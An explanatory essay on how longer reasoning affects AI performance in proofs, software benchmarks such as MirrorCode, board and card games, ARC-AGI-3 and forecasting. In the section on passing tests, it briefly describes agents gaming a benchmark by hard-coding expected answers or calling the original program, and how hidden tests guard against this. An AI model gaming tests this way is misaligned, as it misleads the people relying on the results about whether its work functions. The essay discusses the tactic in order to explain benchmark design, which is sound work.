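A model may fail on a proof because it never finds a workable strategy, or because it finds one but can't turn it into a complete proof in time. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026) measured finding a strategy, which they call discovery, separately from completing the proof, which they call execution.

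The researchers used 57 olympiad problems in algebra, combinatorics and number theory, 35 of them from competitions held in 2026. A model had a budget of eight blocks of 200,000 output tokens. It could use them in one long run, repeatedly criticising and revising its proof, or in several shorter runs. To isolate execution, the researchers gave the model a sketch of a correct strategy, at most 25 words long, and recorded how many blocks it then needed.

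Suppose a model that has no strategy yet finds one in each block with probability α, and let ε(m) be the chance that it completes the proof within m blocks, including the one in which it found the strategy. The chance of solving the problem in one run of K blocks is then

s(K) = Σ α(1 − α)^(k − 1) × ε(K − k + 1), summed over k from 1 to K

Each term covers one block in which the model could find its strategy. A model that finds it in block 6 of 8, for example, has three blocks left to finish the problem. The next table applies the formula to three invented models that each solve a problem 10% of the time in a single block.

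| Model | Finds a strategy, per block | Once it has a strategy | One run of eight blocks | Eight runs of one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | Always finishes in the same block | 57% | 57% |
| B | 20% | Finishes in the same block half the time, otherwise in the next | 81% | 57% |
| C | 20% | Finishes in the same block half the time, otherwise never | 42% | 57% |

All three models would score the same on a test with short runs. But a long run is much better for model B, which often has a good strategy by the time a short run would end. A long run is worse for model C, which can get stuck on a strategy it cannot complete and then needs a fresh start.

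Real models differed similarly. Given the sketch, GPT-5.5 completed 162 of 171 proofs within one block and 168 within eight. Its remaining difficulty was almost entirely in finding ideas. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 113 within one block and 153 within eight, so extra tokens also helped it carry out ideas it already had.

Hasan and colleagues then used the short runs and the sketch experiments to predict how many problems each model would solve in longer runs. For one long run by Opus, treating every block as a fresh chance gave a typical error of 7.2 solved runs out of 171, and including execution reduced the error to 2.9. For GPT-5.5, the simpler assumption was already accurate to within 2.4, and including execution didn't help.

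The method also failed for one model, Muse Spark 1.2. It predicted 78.5 solved runs when the researchers divided the budget among four attempts, but Muse solved 93. Muse generally did better by starting again than by continuing. In 38 of its 171 long runs without a sketch, it stopped because its own reviews found no gap, although it had never produced a correct proof. GPT-5.5 never did this. A proof assistant would have rejected the faulty proofs, and Muse would have kept working.

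The sample is small, with three sketch runs per problem for each model. Another language model graded the proofs, and former olympiad medallists agreed with its verdict on 48 of the 50 they checked. All 57 problems have known solutions that fit into a short sketch, which may not be true of an open research problem.

Even so, the distinction helps explain how OpenAI used its Navier–Stokes budget. It told different groups of agents to explore different approaches, which improves the odds of discovery. It then gave them the Euler solution, which worked rather like a sketch because thousands of agents could start from an approach that had already succeeded on a related problem.

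### High-rank elliptic curves

Progress can be slow even when answers are easy to check. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. Mathematicians can combine solutions in whole numbers or fractions to produce new ones, and the curve's rank is the largest number of such solutions that are independent of each other. To show that a curve has rank at least 32, a searcher need only list 32 solutions and confirm by a routine calculation that they are independent.

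Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) describes a series of AI-assisted searches that raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026, using a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Three increases in about three months is fast for the field, where the previous increase, from 28 to 29, took from 2006 to 2024. But it is slow compared with the hundreds of results in OpenAI's October release, even though each new record is easy to confirm.

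High-rank curves are extremely rare, and rarer still as the rank rises. The search resembles repeated draws from a distribution with a thin tail, so testing more curves with the existing technique probably brings only small gains. A better way of choosing which curves to test could change this.

These searches can't settle the larger question of whether ranks have a limit. Finding a curve of rank 33 would leave open whether rank 34 exists, and failing to find one wouldn't prove that none exists. An answer requires a general proof, so a system would have to search through possible arguments instead of curves.

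### Rebuilding a program from a working original

Software rarely comes with a specification as precise as a theorem. A working program can provide one, because any input to it has a definite right output. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, relies on this. An agent has to rebuild an entire program without the internet or the original source code, using documentation, example tests and a copy of the original that it can run but cannot read. When the agent is unsure how its program should handle an input, it can run the original on that input and compare the outputs.

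This suits long runs because the agent can make any number of quick, exact comparisons. Progress is also visible, since individual tests start to pass long before the whole program works.

Epoch AI's original experiments allowed up to a billion tokens per attempt, except on the largest programs. Its current leaderboard allows ten billion tokens and seven days. Many other software benchmarks cost only $1 to $10 per task. One MirrorCode run lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

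In the agents' best-known result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. The best versions passed all but one of the 2,001 tests, failing on a rarely used command for editing dates. MirrorCode requires every test to pass, so gotree still counts as unsolved.

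The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that in mid-2026 Opus 4.7 solved the most tasks, 56%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 32%. All the models reliably rebuilt the small programs, but none rebuilt a large one. Even in failed attempts, they typically passed at least 90% of the tests.

The gap between 90% and 100% suggests where the returns to thinking time start to shrink. The agent can run the original program to see the right output for any input, but it has to think of the input first. Common features appear in the documentation and the example tests, but an unusual combination of options may appear in neither. Extra tokens help only if the agent uses them to look for such cases.

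Some of the success may come from memory, because the target programs are public and their code may have been in the models' training data. But memory can't explain all the results. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they seemed to have memorised.

### Passing tests and writing good code

If an agent can see every test, it can pass them all without writing a working program. Suppose a calculator has three tests: 2 + 2, 5 + 7 and 10 + 1. A program that stores the answers 4, 12 and 11 passes all three but can't add 3 + 3. MirrorCode guards against this by keeping an average of 34% of its tests hidden. It also runs the finished program in a separate environment without the original program, so an agent can't pass by submitting code that calls the original.

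Hidden tests can still miss rare faults. If a fault affects 1% of inputs, the chance that 500 random tests all miss it is less than 1%. If it affects 0.1% of inputs, the chance is about 61%. A larger thinking budget doesn't fix this and can make it worse. An agent that keeps revising until every visible test passes will remove the faults those tests detect and leave the others.

A program can also give the right output for every possible input and still be badly written. Suppose an agent rebuilds a toolkit in which 40 commands print a date. One version uses a single shared function for dates, and another repeats the same ten lines in all 40 commands. Both pass every test. If users later ask for a different date format, an engineer has to make one change to the first version and 40 to the second, and missing any of them leaves a bug.

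MirrorCode compares only outputs, so it would score the two versions equally. The score gives an agent that uses a billion tokens to pass the tests no incentive to produce the better design. Testers could measure part of the difference by asking for later changes and recording how much work each one takes. But they would have to guess which changes real users will want, and a design that handles those well may handle others badly.

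Work for an employer adds more requirements of this kind. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. These tasks were general office work, so the result is only indirect evidence about code. But a colleague who takes over a program also judges whether it is easy to understand and safe to change, and may not know until months after it has passed its tests.

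## Games: looking ahead against rules and opponents

In chess, as in mathematics, a program never needs outside information, because the rules determine what every move does and who has won. But in chess an opponent picks every second move, so a plan is good only if it works against the best replies.

### How a program looks ahead

A traditional chess program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, and so on to some depth. It scores the positions at the end with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates who is winning, for example by counting pieces. It then works back to the current position, giving each earlier position the highest score among the positions that follow it if it is the program's turn, or the lowest if it is the opponent's.

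Suppose the program can play A or B. The opponent's replies to A lead to scores of +1 and +4, and the replies to B lead to −3 and +9. A competent opponent will choose the reply with the lower score, so A is worth +1, B is worth −3, and the program plays A. Looking further ahead helps because the scores are crude estimates. A count of pieces may show the program a queen ahead when it is about to lose its own queen.

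A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. Counting each side's move separately, looking two moves ahead means scoring 1,225 positions, four means 1.5 million, and ten means 2.8 quadrillion. Each extra move multiplies the work by 35, so ten times the computation extends the search by only about 0.65 of a move (log 10 / log 35).

Programs can skip much of this work. In the example, once the program has scored A at +1 and found the −3 reply to B, it can ignore every other reply to B, since B is already worse. This pruning works best when the program examines the strongest moves first. In the ideal case, the work for a depth of d moves grows roughly as 35^(d/2) instead of 35^d. Looking four moves ahead then takes about 2,450 positions, and ten times the computation adds about 1.3 moves of depth. With or without pruning, depth grows only with the logarithm of the computation.

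A neural network can make the search far more selective. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, uses a network that estimates a position's value and gives each possible move a preference score (*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, 2024). The search devotes most of its computation to moves that the network rates highly or that have scored well so far. If this narrows 35 moves to three serious ones, ten times the computation lets the search look about 2.1 moves further ahead. But if the network gives a winning move a low preference score, the search may reach it late or not at all.

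### Trading training for search in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones, who is not the economist behind the recipe model, measured how far search can replace training in the game of Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Hex has simple rules, never ends in a draw, and gets harder as the board grows.

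Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. Each pair of snapshots for the same board size played 1,024 games. The best snapshots also played MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on these boards, which let Jones set perfect play at zero on the Elo scale. The strongest models split their games evenly with MoHex.

Jones then took a selection of 9×9 snapshots and varied the search at playing time from one position per move to 512. Strength followed an S-shaped curve, with a steep rise between two flatter stretches and perfect play as the upper limit. Because the search used in training had stayed fixed at 64 positions, all the variation along each curve came from thinking time. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) later refitted some of these data with a formula that accurately predicted results beyond the data used to fit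 it.

Each tenfold increase in training let a model reach the same strength with about 15 times less search. A network that needed to search 450 positions per move would need about 30 after ten times the training, and two after a hundred times. Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, and suggested that it didn't because search has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. But training happens once and search happens at every move, so the balance of training and search that uses the least compute depends on how many games the program will play.

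Each extra row and column multiplied the training computation needed for perfect play by about seven, so the 9×9 board needed roughly 100,000 times as much as the 3×3. MoHex could supply perfect play only on boards up to 9×9, so the experiment can't show whether the exchange rate holds where perfect play is unknown.

### What a doubling is worth in chess and Go

Chess programmers usually measure the value of thinking time by the Elo points gained from doubling it. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the engine Stockfish 8 plays a copy of itself that has half as much time, for example 45 seconds for 40 moves instead of 90. Repeating the match with shorter and shorter times gives the gain from each doubling.

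Informal estimates for engines of that era fall from about 300 points per doubling at very small budgets to about 70 at ordinary ones and about 30 after ten or so doublings. Those gains correspond to scoring 85%, 60% and 54% against the slower copy. The figures are rough because chance alone can easily shift the result of a 100-game match by 30 points, and matches between copies of one engine tend to overstate the gain. However, the decline is too large to be explained by these two problems.

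For today's best chess engines, the gain from extra thinking time may have nearly vanished. In a chess programming forum thread titled *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass puts it at almost zero Elo, compared with about 70 in the past.

Draws account for part of this. If 90% of games are drawn and the engine with more time wins all the rest, it scores 55%, a lead of only 35 Elo points. At 98% draws, the lead cannot exceed seven points, however much better its moves are. Blass guesses that doublings would be worth more if the rules of chess excluded draws.

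Even then, the curve would flatten as play neared perfection because, as a reply in the same thread points out, a longer search would change the chosen move less and less often. In *Doubling of time control*, Laskos estimated that the engine Komodo would reach this limit at a rating of about 3,700 to 3,800, where doubling its time would add nothing and every game against itself would be drawn. Laskos later backed away from some of the more general claims about such limits, so this number is a guess.

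Go separates the two causes because the usual half-point in its scoring prevents draws. DeepMind reported in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055 without search, while the full program reached 5,185. The whole search therefore added more than 2,000 points, but the last doubling could still have added little. Two perfect Go players would split their games, each winning with the favoured colour, so the curve has to flatten eventually, as it did in Hex.

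### Poker and hidden cards

The best move in chess depends only on the position on the board, but in poker it also depends on what the opponent believes about the player's hidden cards. Those beliefs depend on how the player would have acted with different cards.

In a tiny version of the game, the pot holds $100. One player has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, with equal probability, and the opponent has a middling hand and can't tell which. The player may bet $100, and the opponent may call or fold. The player always bets the unbeatable hand, so the player's only decision is how often to bluff with the worthless one. The table shows the player's average winnings, treating the $100 already in the pot as belonging to neither player.

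| Worthless hands the player bluffs | Opponent always folds | Opponent always calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | $100 |
| Half | $75 | $75 |
| All | $100 | $50 |

Bluffing half the time guarantees the player an average of $75, and no other frequency guarantees as much. The opponent can also keep the player's average to $75 by calling at random half the time. Against that opponent, bluffing with a worthless hand earns the same on average as giving up. A search that only compared the two moves would rate them equal, and would not show that the player must bluff half the time to guarantee the $75.

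Poker programs must therefore search for mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each action with each possible hand. They also hit a different kind of ceiling, because once the player bluffs half the time, a thousand times more thinking can't raise the guarantee above $75. The player can win more from an opponent who makes mistakes, for instance by never bluffing someone who always calls. But if that opponent notices and starts to fold, the player's winnings fall from $100 to $50.

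Libratus applied these ideas to two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a game with 10^161 decision points according to *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* (2017). In January 2017 it beat four top specialists over 120,000 hands. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm describe how it worked. Before the match, Libratus solved a simplified version of the game to get a "blueprint", which was detailed for the early betting rounds and only approximate for the later ones. When a hand reached a later round, Libratus built a finer model of the rest of the hand and solved it during play. A third component improved the blueprint.

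The second step was the thinking time, which required a precaution that chess programs don't need. Brown and Sandholm made Libratus fit its solution for the rest of a hand to the blueprint for the whole game, because the opponent's likely cards depend on what happened earlier. If the program assumed a fixed set of likely cards, an opponent could profit by reaching the same point with different ones.

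Since the two players alternate positions, two perfect players break even in the long run. A program that plays almost perfectly can't lose much to anyone, and its profit comes from its opponents' errors.

That guarantee holds only for two players. In 2019 Brown and Sandholm presented Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player tables over 10,000 hands. Its search looked only a limited distance ahead. Where it stopped, it allowed for each player finishing the hand in several different styles instead of assigning one fixed score. Pluribus showed that search can also help with six players, although there is no fixed value at which improvement has to stop.

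### Games with undisclosed rules

A program can't look ahead if it doesn't know what its moves do. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a test built around this difficulty. Each of its games shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and allows up to seven kinds of action. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with a person. If a person needs 10 actions to finish a level and a model needs 100, the model gets (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. Reasoning between actions doesn't count, so the scoring rewards thinking for a long time before each move. Even so, the leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest setting, scored between 0.1% and 0.5% when the benchmark launched in March 2026.

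People solved every game, partly because the designers had ten members of the public try each one and kept only the games that at least two of them finished. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

A program that hardly reasons could do better than the language models of 2025 on an early version of the ARC-AGI-3 test. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) describe it in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*. The program recorded every state it reached and systematically tried untested actions, solving a median of 30 of 52 levels. Its advantage was a reliable memory of what it had already tried.

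Memory also mattered for language models. The standard set-up discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of a long history, so OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

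ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* provides the best evidence on thinking time. It reports results on 55 non-public games at six levels of reasoning effort, in both the standard set-up and one adapted to keep the model's reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapted score | Adapted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
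| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In the adapted set-up, going from no reasoning to the maximum added 1.9 points, about one game's worth. In the standard set-up, going from low to maximum reasoning added 45 points. A model needs much less thinking per move when it remembers its earlier conclusions than when it has to reconstruct the game every time.

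The higher settings generally cost less, which complicates the comparison. More thinking per move probably meant fewer wasted moves and so a shorter game. A plot of the standard scores against dollars spent would show results getting worse as spending rose, because the most expensive runs were mostly those in which the model was struggling.

The adapted column is also flat partly because scores are capped at 100%. At maximum effort, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline, and using even fewer would barely change the score. Even at "none", the model may do some thinking in the visible text it writes with each move.

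So the reasoning setting explains little of the rise from under 1% to nearly 100%. Changing the set-up added between 36 and 80 points at the same reasoning setting. Changing the model mattered about as much. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* compares two models in the same standard set-up, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. The effects are hard to separate completely because the adapted set-up keeps the reasoning, joining hundreds of short bursts of thought into one long one, and in that sense made thinking time usable without adding more.

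Results from November fit this reading. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in the adapted set-up and 70.3% in the standard one, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%.

Some systems go further and turn an unknown game into a known one. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against all observations so far, and correct it when a prediction failed. Once the program was accurate, the model could plan inside it without using any actions in the real game, much as a chess engine does. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games this way. That score somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the public games are easier and the researchers reran games on which the model scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting, then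 kept the better result.

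## Forecasting and factual recall: problems that lack information

Extra thinking time helps with forecasting and factual recall only as far as the available evidence allows. A chess program has all the information it needs to find the best move, but a forecaster asked whether a government will fall by March does not, because some of the events that will decide the answer haven't happened yet. Questions about known facts can be just as hard to reason out, since a model that never learned a minor official's birthday can't deduce it from the name.

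### The floor on forecasting error

Researchers usually grade probability forecasts with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

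Let q be the best probability that anyone could give from the available evidence, and p the actual forecast. The event happens with probability q and then costs (1 − p)². Otherwise the forecast costs p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Good thinking can bring the forecast p closer to q and so reduce the first term to zero, but it can't reduce q(1 − q), which is therefore the lowest possible expected score. For an event whose best estimate is 80%, a hasty forecaster who says 60% can expect a score of 0.20, and one who thinks carefully enough to reach 80% can expect the minimum, 0.16. More thinking can't improve on that, and drifting up to 95% would worsen the expected score to 0.18.

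New evidence can lower the floor because it changes q. Suppose a poll due tomorrow has a 75% chance of raising the best estimate from 80% to 95% and a 25% chance of lowering it to 35%. A forecaster who waits for the poll can expect a score of about 0.09.

### Facts a model never learned

Factual recall is the extreme case, because without the right evidence even the best guess may be close to worthless. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, treat obscure facts as the results of a lottery. Each question has m equally likely answers, and knowing one fact gives no clue to any other. A system with a large thinking budget may question the trained model as often as it likes and combine the replies in any way, but everything it learns about the answer has to come from the model. This gives

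I(A; final answer | question) ≤ I(A; trained model | question)

Here A is the right answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the training data contained no information about the fact, the right-hand side is zero and the answer is a guess. A guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, however many tokens the model writes.

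Zhao and colleagues turn this into a limit on accuracy, (I + 1) / log₂ m, with information measured in bits. The limit is loose. If a model knows only which half of the year a birthday falls in, it has one bit, and the formula allows up to 23% accuracy, though the model's real chance of naming the right day is about 0.5%.

The researchers then gave 14 reasoning models three sets of difficult factual questions, without access to search. OpenAI's o4-mini used over eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed on any of the three sets. GPT-5 gained a few points between low and medium effort on a test that requires combining several facts, but nothing more at high effort. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained over six points on one test when their reasoning budgets rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, mainly because they could not finish their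 reasoning with the smallest budgets. Doubling the budget to 2,048 tokens did not help further.

Wrong answers often became more common as models reasoned longer. On one test, GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers rose by over 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. Most models had instructions to say "I don't know" unless they were sure, but longer reasoning made some of them guess more often. On the same test, 95% of the small model gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers were to questions it had declined to answer at lower reasoning effort.

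These experiments cover budgets of at most several thousand tokens, so they can't rule out slow gains at much larger ones. The theorem rules out such gains, but only for facts the model has no information about. If a model has partly learned a fact, or can infer it from others it has learned, more thinking may still help.

### Why mathematics escapes the limit

A model working on a mathematics problem, like one making a forecast or recalling a fact, has only its training and the question, yet its results can improve for a very long time with more thinking. The claim that thinking can't add information therefore seems too broad an explanation for a plateau, because it would rule out this improvement too.

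A mathematical question, by contrast, already fixes its answer. Few people know that the 10,000th prime number is 104,729, but anyone with enough computing power could work it out from the question alone. In the notation of the theorem, A has no uncertainty left once the question is given, so both sides of the inequality are zero even for a model that is always right. The accuracy limit doesn't apply either, because it assumes that all m answers are equally likely given the question. Thinking makes the information in the question usable without adding any information about the prime.

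This suggests testing any problem by asking whether a reasoner with unlimited computing power could find the answer from the same material. Such a reasoner could find the prime but not the birthday. For a forecasting question, it could find q but not the outcome.

Real forecasts can be far from q even when the forecaster has the evidence. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues describe a question about whether a Nigerian lecturers' union would hold a nationwide strike of at least a week. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 gave the strike a 72% chance, relying on the union president's statement that there would be "no going back". The agent had also read that the union would meet again before deciding, but left this out of its final analysis. A stronger system gave 30%, and no such strike took place. One outcome can't prove that 30% was the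 better forecast, but leaving out the meeting was a mistake either way, and better thinking could have caught it.

### Buying evidence with tokens

An agent that can search may use extra thinking time to gather more evidence. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on questions about hard-to-find information, with and without a search tool. With search, more thinking time raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and halved the share of wrong answers. Without search, accuracy stayed the same even with nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, and the share of wrong answers rose by over ten percentage points.

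*FUTURESIM* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on forecasting, replaying the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time. Agents forecast 330 events that happened after their training ended, and they can search a collection of about seven million articles, which grows daily. They have to think of the possible outcomes themselves and can revise their forecasts at any time. GPT-5.5 did best, ranking the true outcome first on 25% of the questions. In a single run it read and wrote about 12 million tokens.

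Across its five reasoning settings, GPT-5.5 became more accurate with effort up to "high", which did significantly better than the lower settings. The top setting, "xhigh", brought no further improvement. The model also made many more tool calls at "high" than at lower settings, so the improvement came from both thinking and searching.

GPT-5.5's accuracy plateaued after "high", but it rose from 24.8% to 31.2% when Goel and colleagues had the model forecast each question separately, from scratch, one day before the answer was known. The agent in the simulation could have read the same articles by then, but it had to divide its attention among hundreds of questions and tended to stay close to its earlier forecasts. Forecasting each question separately fixed this, while a higher reasoning setting did not.

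Evidence had a larger effect. When no new articles arrived during the simulation, accuracy fell to 17.9%. When the model forecast each question separately and had only the results of one search on the question's title, it was about half as accurate as when it could search freely.

Agents can also share what they find. FutureSearch's *Forecasting accuracy scales with research* describes a library of 52,000 findings, such as the date of a court order or the schedule of a board meeting, which the forecasting company extracted from its agents' earlier research. The company showed agents the findings relevant to each question and asked them to update their forecasts. As the library grew from 100 findings to 52,000, the improvement in GPT-5.6 Sol's Brier score grew from 0.0004 to 0.0166, and it was still growing at the largest size. Claude Opus 5 improved by only 0.0022, probably because it had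 already found most of the important facts itself.

FutureSearch explains the long rise with the same formula as coverage. If one research run has a 5% chance of finding a particular fact, it takes 14 runs for an even chance of finding it at least once. A shared library keeps those rare discoveries for every later forecast. However, the library's findings came from research on the same questions FutureSearch used for the test, so it might help less with a subject no agent has researched.

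### Thought, retrieval and averaging

A larger forecasting budget usually increases the length of reasoning, the number of searches and the number of separate forecasts all together. To separate the effects of a forecasting system's parts, Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, changed one part at a time. The system ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on 400 questions from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. Half were "market" questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half were "dataset" questions, about whether a figure such as a share price would rise.

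The table shows changes in the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √average Brier score). Higher is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 50. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| Change to the system | Market questions | Dataset questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove web search | −8.4 | −0.7* | −4.6 |
| Remove the running summary of evidence and probability | −2.5 | −3.6 | −3.0 |
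| Use a medium thinking budget | +0.4* | −0.1* | +0.2* |
| Use one forecast instead of the average of five | −1.8 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Show the current market price | +7.1 | +0.2* | +3.7 |

On market questions, the system's average Brier score was about 0.10 without search, 0.05 with search, and 0.025 with search and the market price. Changing the thinking budget made no measurable difference. But Murphy compared only two settings, and both allowed the model to reason, so the result provides little evidence about forecasts made without reasoning.

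Averaging helps because it cancels random differences between runs. Suppose separate forecasts of the same event scatter around a mean of m with variance v. The average of K independent forecasts then has an expected Brier score of

(m − q)² + v/K + q(1 − q)

Liptay and colleagues found a standard deviation of about eight percentage points for Opus 4.6 on difficult questions, which gives a v of about 0.0064. Averaging ten forecasts instead of one improves the expected score by 0.0058, and averaging 100 adds only another 0.0006. The gains therefore plateau quickly, and averaging does not reduce (m − q)², the error that all the runs share.

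Combining different models can reduce the shared error as well. In Liptay and colleagues' tests on about 1,400 questions, the averaged forecasts of four agents scored 0.125, while the best single agent scored 0.130. But including weak forecasters can make an average worse. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best AI systems in a tournament roughly matched a team of expert humans, while a team of all 274 systems did far worse.

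Averaging several forecasts helps partly because each run does its own research and can find different evidence. FutureSearch repeated the final step of a forecast with the evidence held fixed and found that this step accounted for only 22% to 29% of the variation between complete runs. The rest came from differences in what the agents had found.

FutureSearch concludes that search limits forecasting more than reasoning does. The evidence from Liptay and colleagues, who also work there, is more mixed. Opus 4.6 scored 0.131 with its own research and 0.153 with summaries that someone else had prepared (lower is better), so doing its own research clearly helped. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.129 with those summaries, while its predecessor scored 0.138 with the same summaries and prompt, so the older model had not made full use of the evidence.

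### How AI compares with the best human forecasters

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench collected their predictions once, in July 2024, and adjusts for question difficulty to compare them with AI systems tested on later questions. In late 2025 the superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* equated that lead with about a year of AI progress and projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026.

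The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute warned that its statistical link to the 2024 predictions becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

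Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their predictions, while their usual method relies on discussion and frequent updates. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the differences it describes are real.

A tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of old human data because people and AI systems answer the same new questions. In the second quarter of 2025, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 20 points per question. According to Metaculus, their lead had shrunk to 1.25 points by spring 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from a 4.87-point human lead to a 2.37-point AI lead. Wilson reports a human lead of 0.26 points for the summer, which chance could easily explain. Four of the ten professionals still individually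 beat every AI system.

As of late 2026, the best AI systems are about as good as the best people at forecasting questions that resolve within months. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) thinks language models are now close to the best people, having argued a year earlier that they could not compete. De Neufville has since worked with an AI forecasting company.

### What the market price contributes

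On ForecastBench's market questions, both the people and the AI systems on the main leaderboard had access to a recent market price, so a system could do well by copying it. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. Two good forecasters working separately would also tend to agree, so the correlation alone doesn't prove copying.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that a forecaster who simply submitted the price shown would score 70.9 on the Brier Index. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored a median of 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always saying 50%. With the price, their median was 68.1, so they would have scored higher by copying it without further thought.

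Dominus tested 527 sets of forecasts and found that 442 were significantly worse than the price. None was significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, scoring about five points more than a forecaster would get by copying the price. Other people had singled out both before Dominus ran the tests, so it is reasonable to judge them without the correction, and both are then significantly better than the price.

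Other evidence supports this. Murphy found that none of four leading outside systems, including an earlier one from Cassi, reliably beat the market price, although Murphy's own system did. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026), a company preprint, examined 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found that leading models add almost no information beyond the price, and that this amount has not increased as the models have grown.

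A system that relies on the market price will plateau at roughly the market's accuracy, but more accurate forecasts are possible. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 races made the day before the US midterm elections. Assuming a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided, the superforecasters scored 0.086 and the prediction market Polymarket scored 0.101, where lower is better. The superforecasters also led if the Republican won there. This is weak evidence because a national swing affects all the races together, but it suggests that public information can support better forecasts than the market's.

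### How far away the floor is

Nobody knows how close today's forecasters are to the lowest achievable error. An election happens only once, so we can't observe whether the best attainable probability was 60% or 80%. Liptay and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 eight times on each of 200 difficult questions, and on 89 of them all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. Some of these may have been excellent forecasts of unlikely events that happened anyway. Others may have been mistakes a better forecaster would have avoided, and the results look the same in both cases.

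A well-calibrated forecaster can still be inaccurate. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Someone who assigns every question the overall base rate is perfectly calibrated, but would score about 0.20 on these questions. Of the four agents that Liptay and colleagues compared, Grok 4.20 was the best calibrated and the least accurate.

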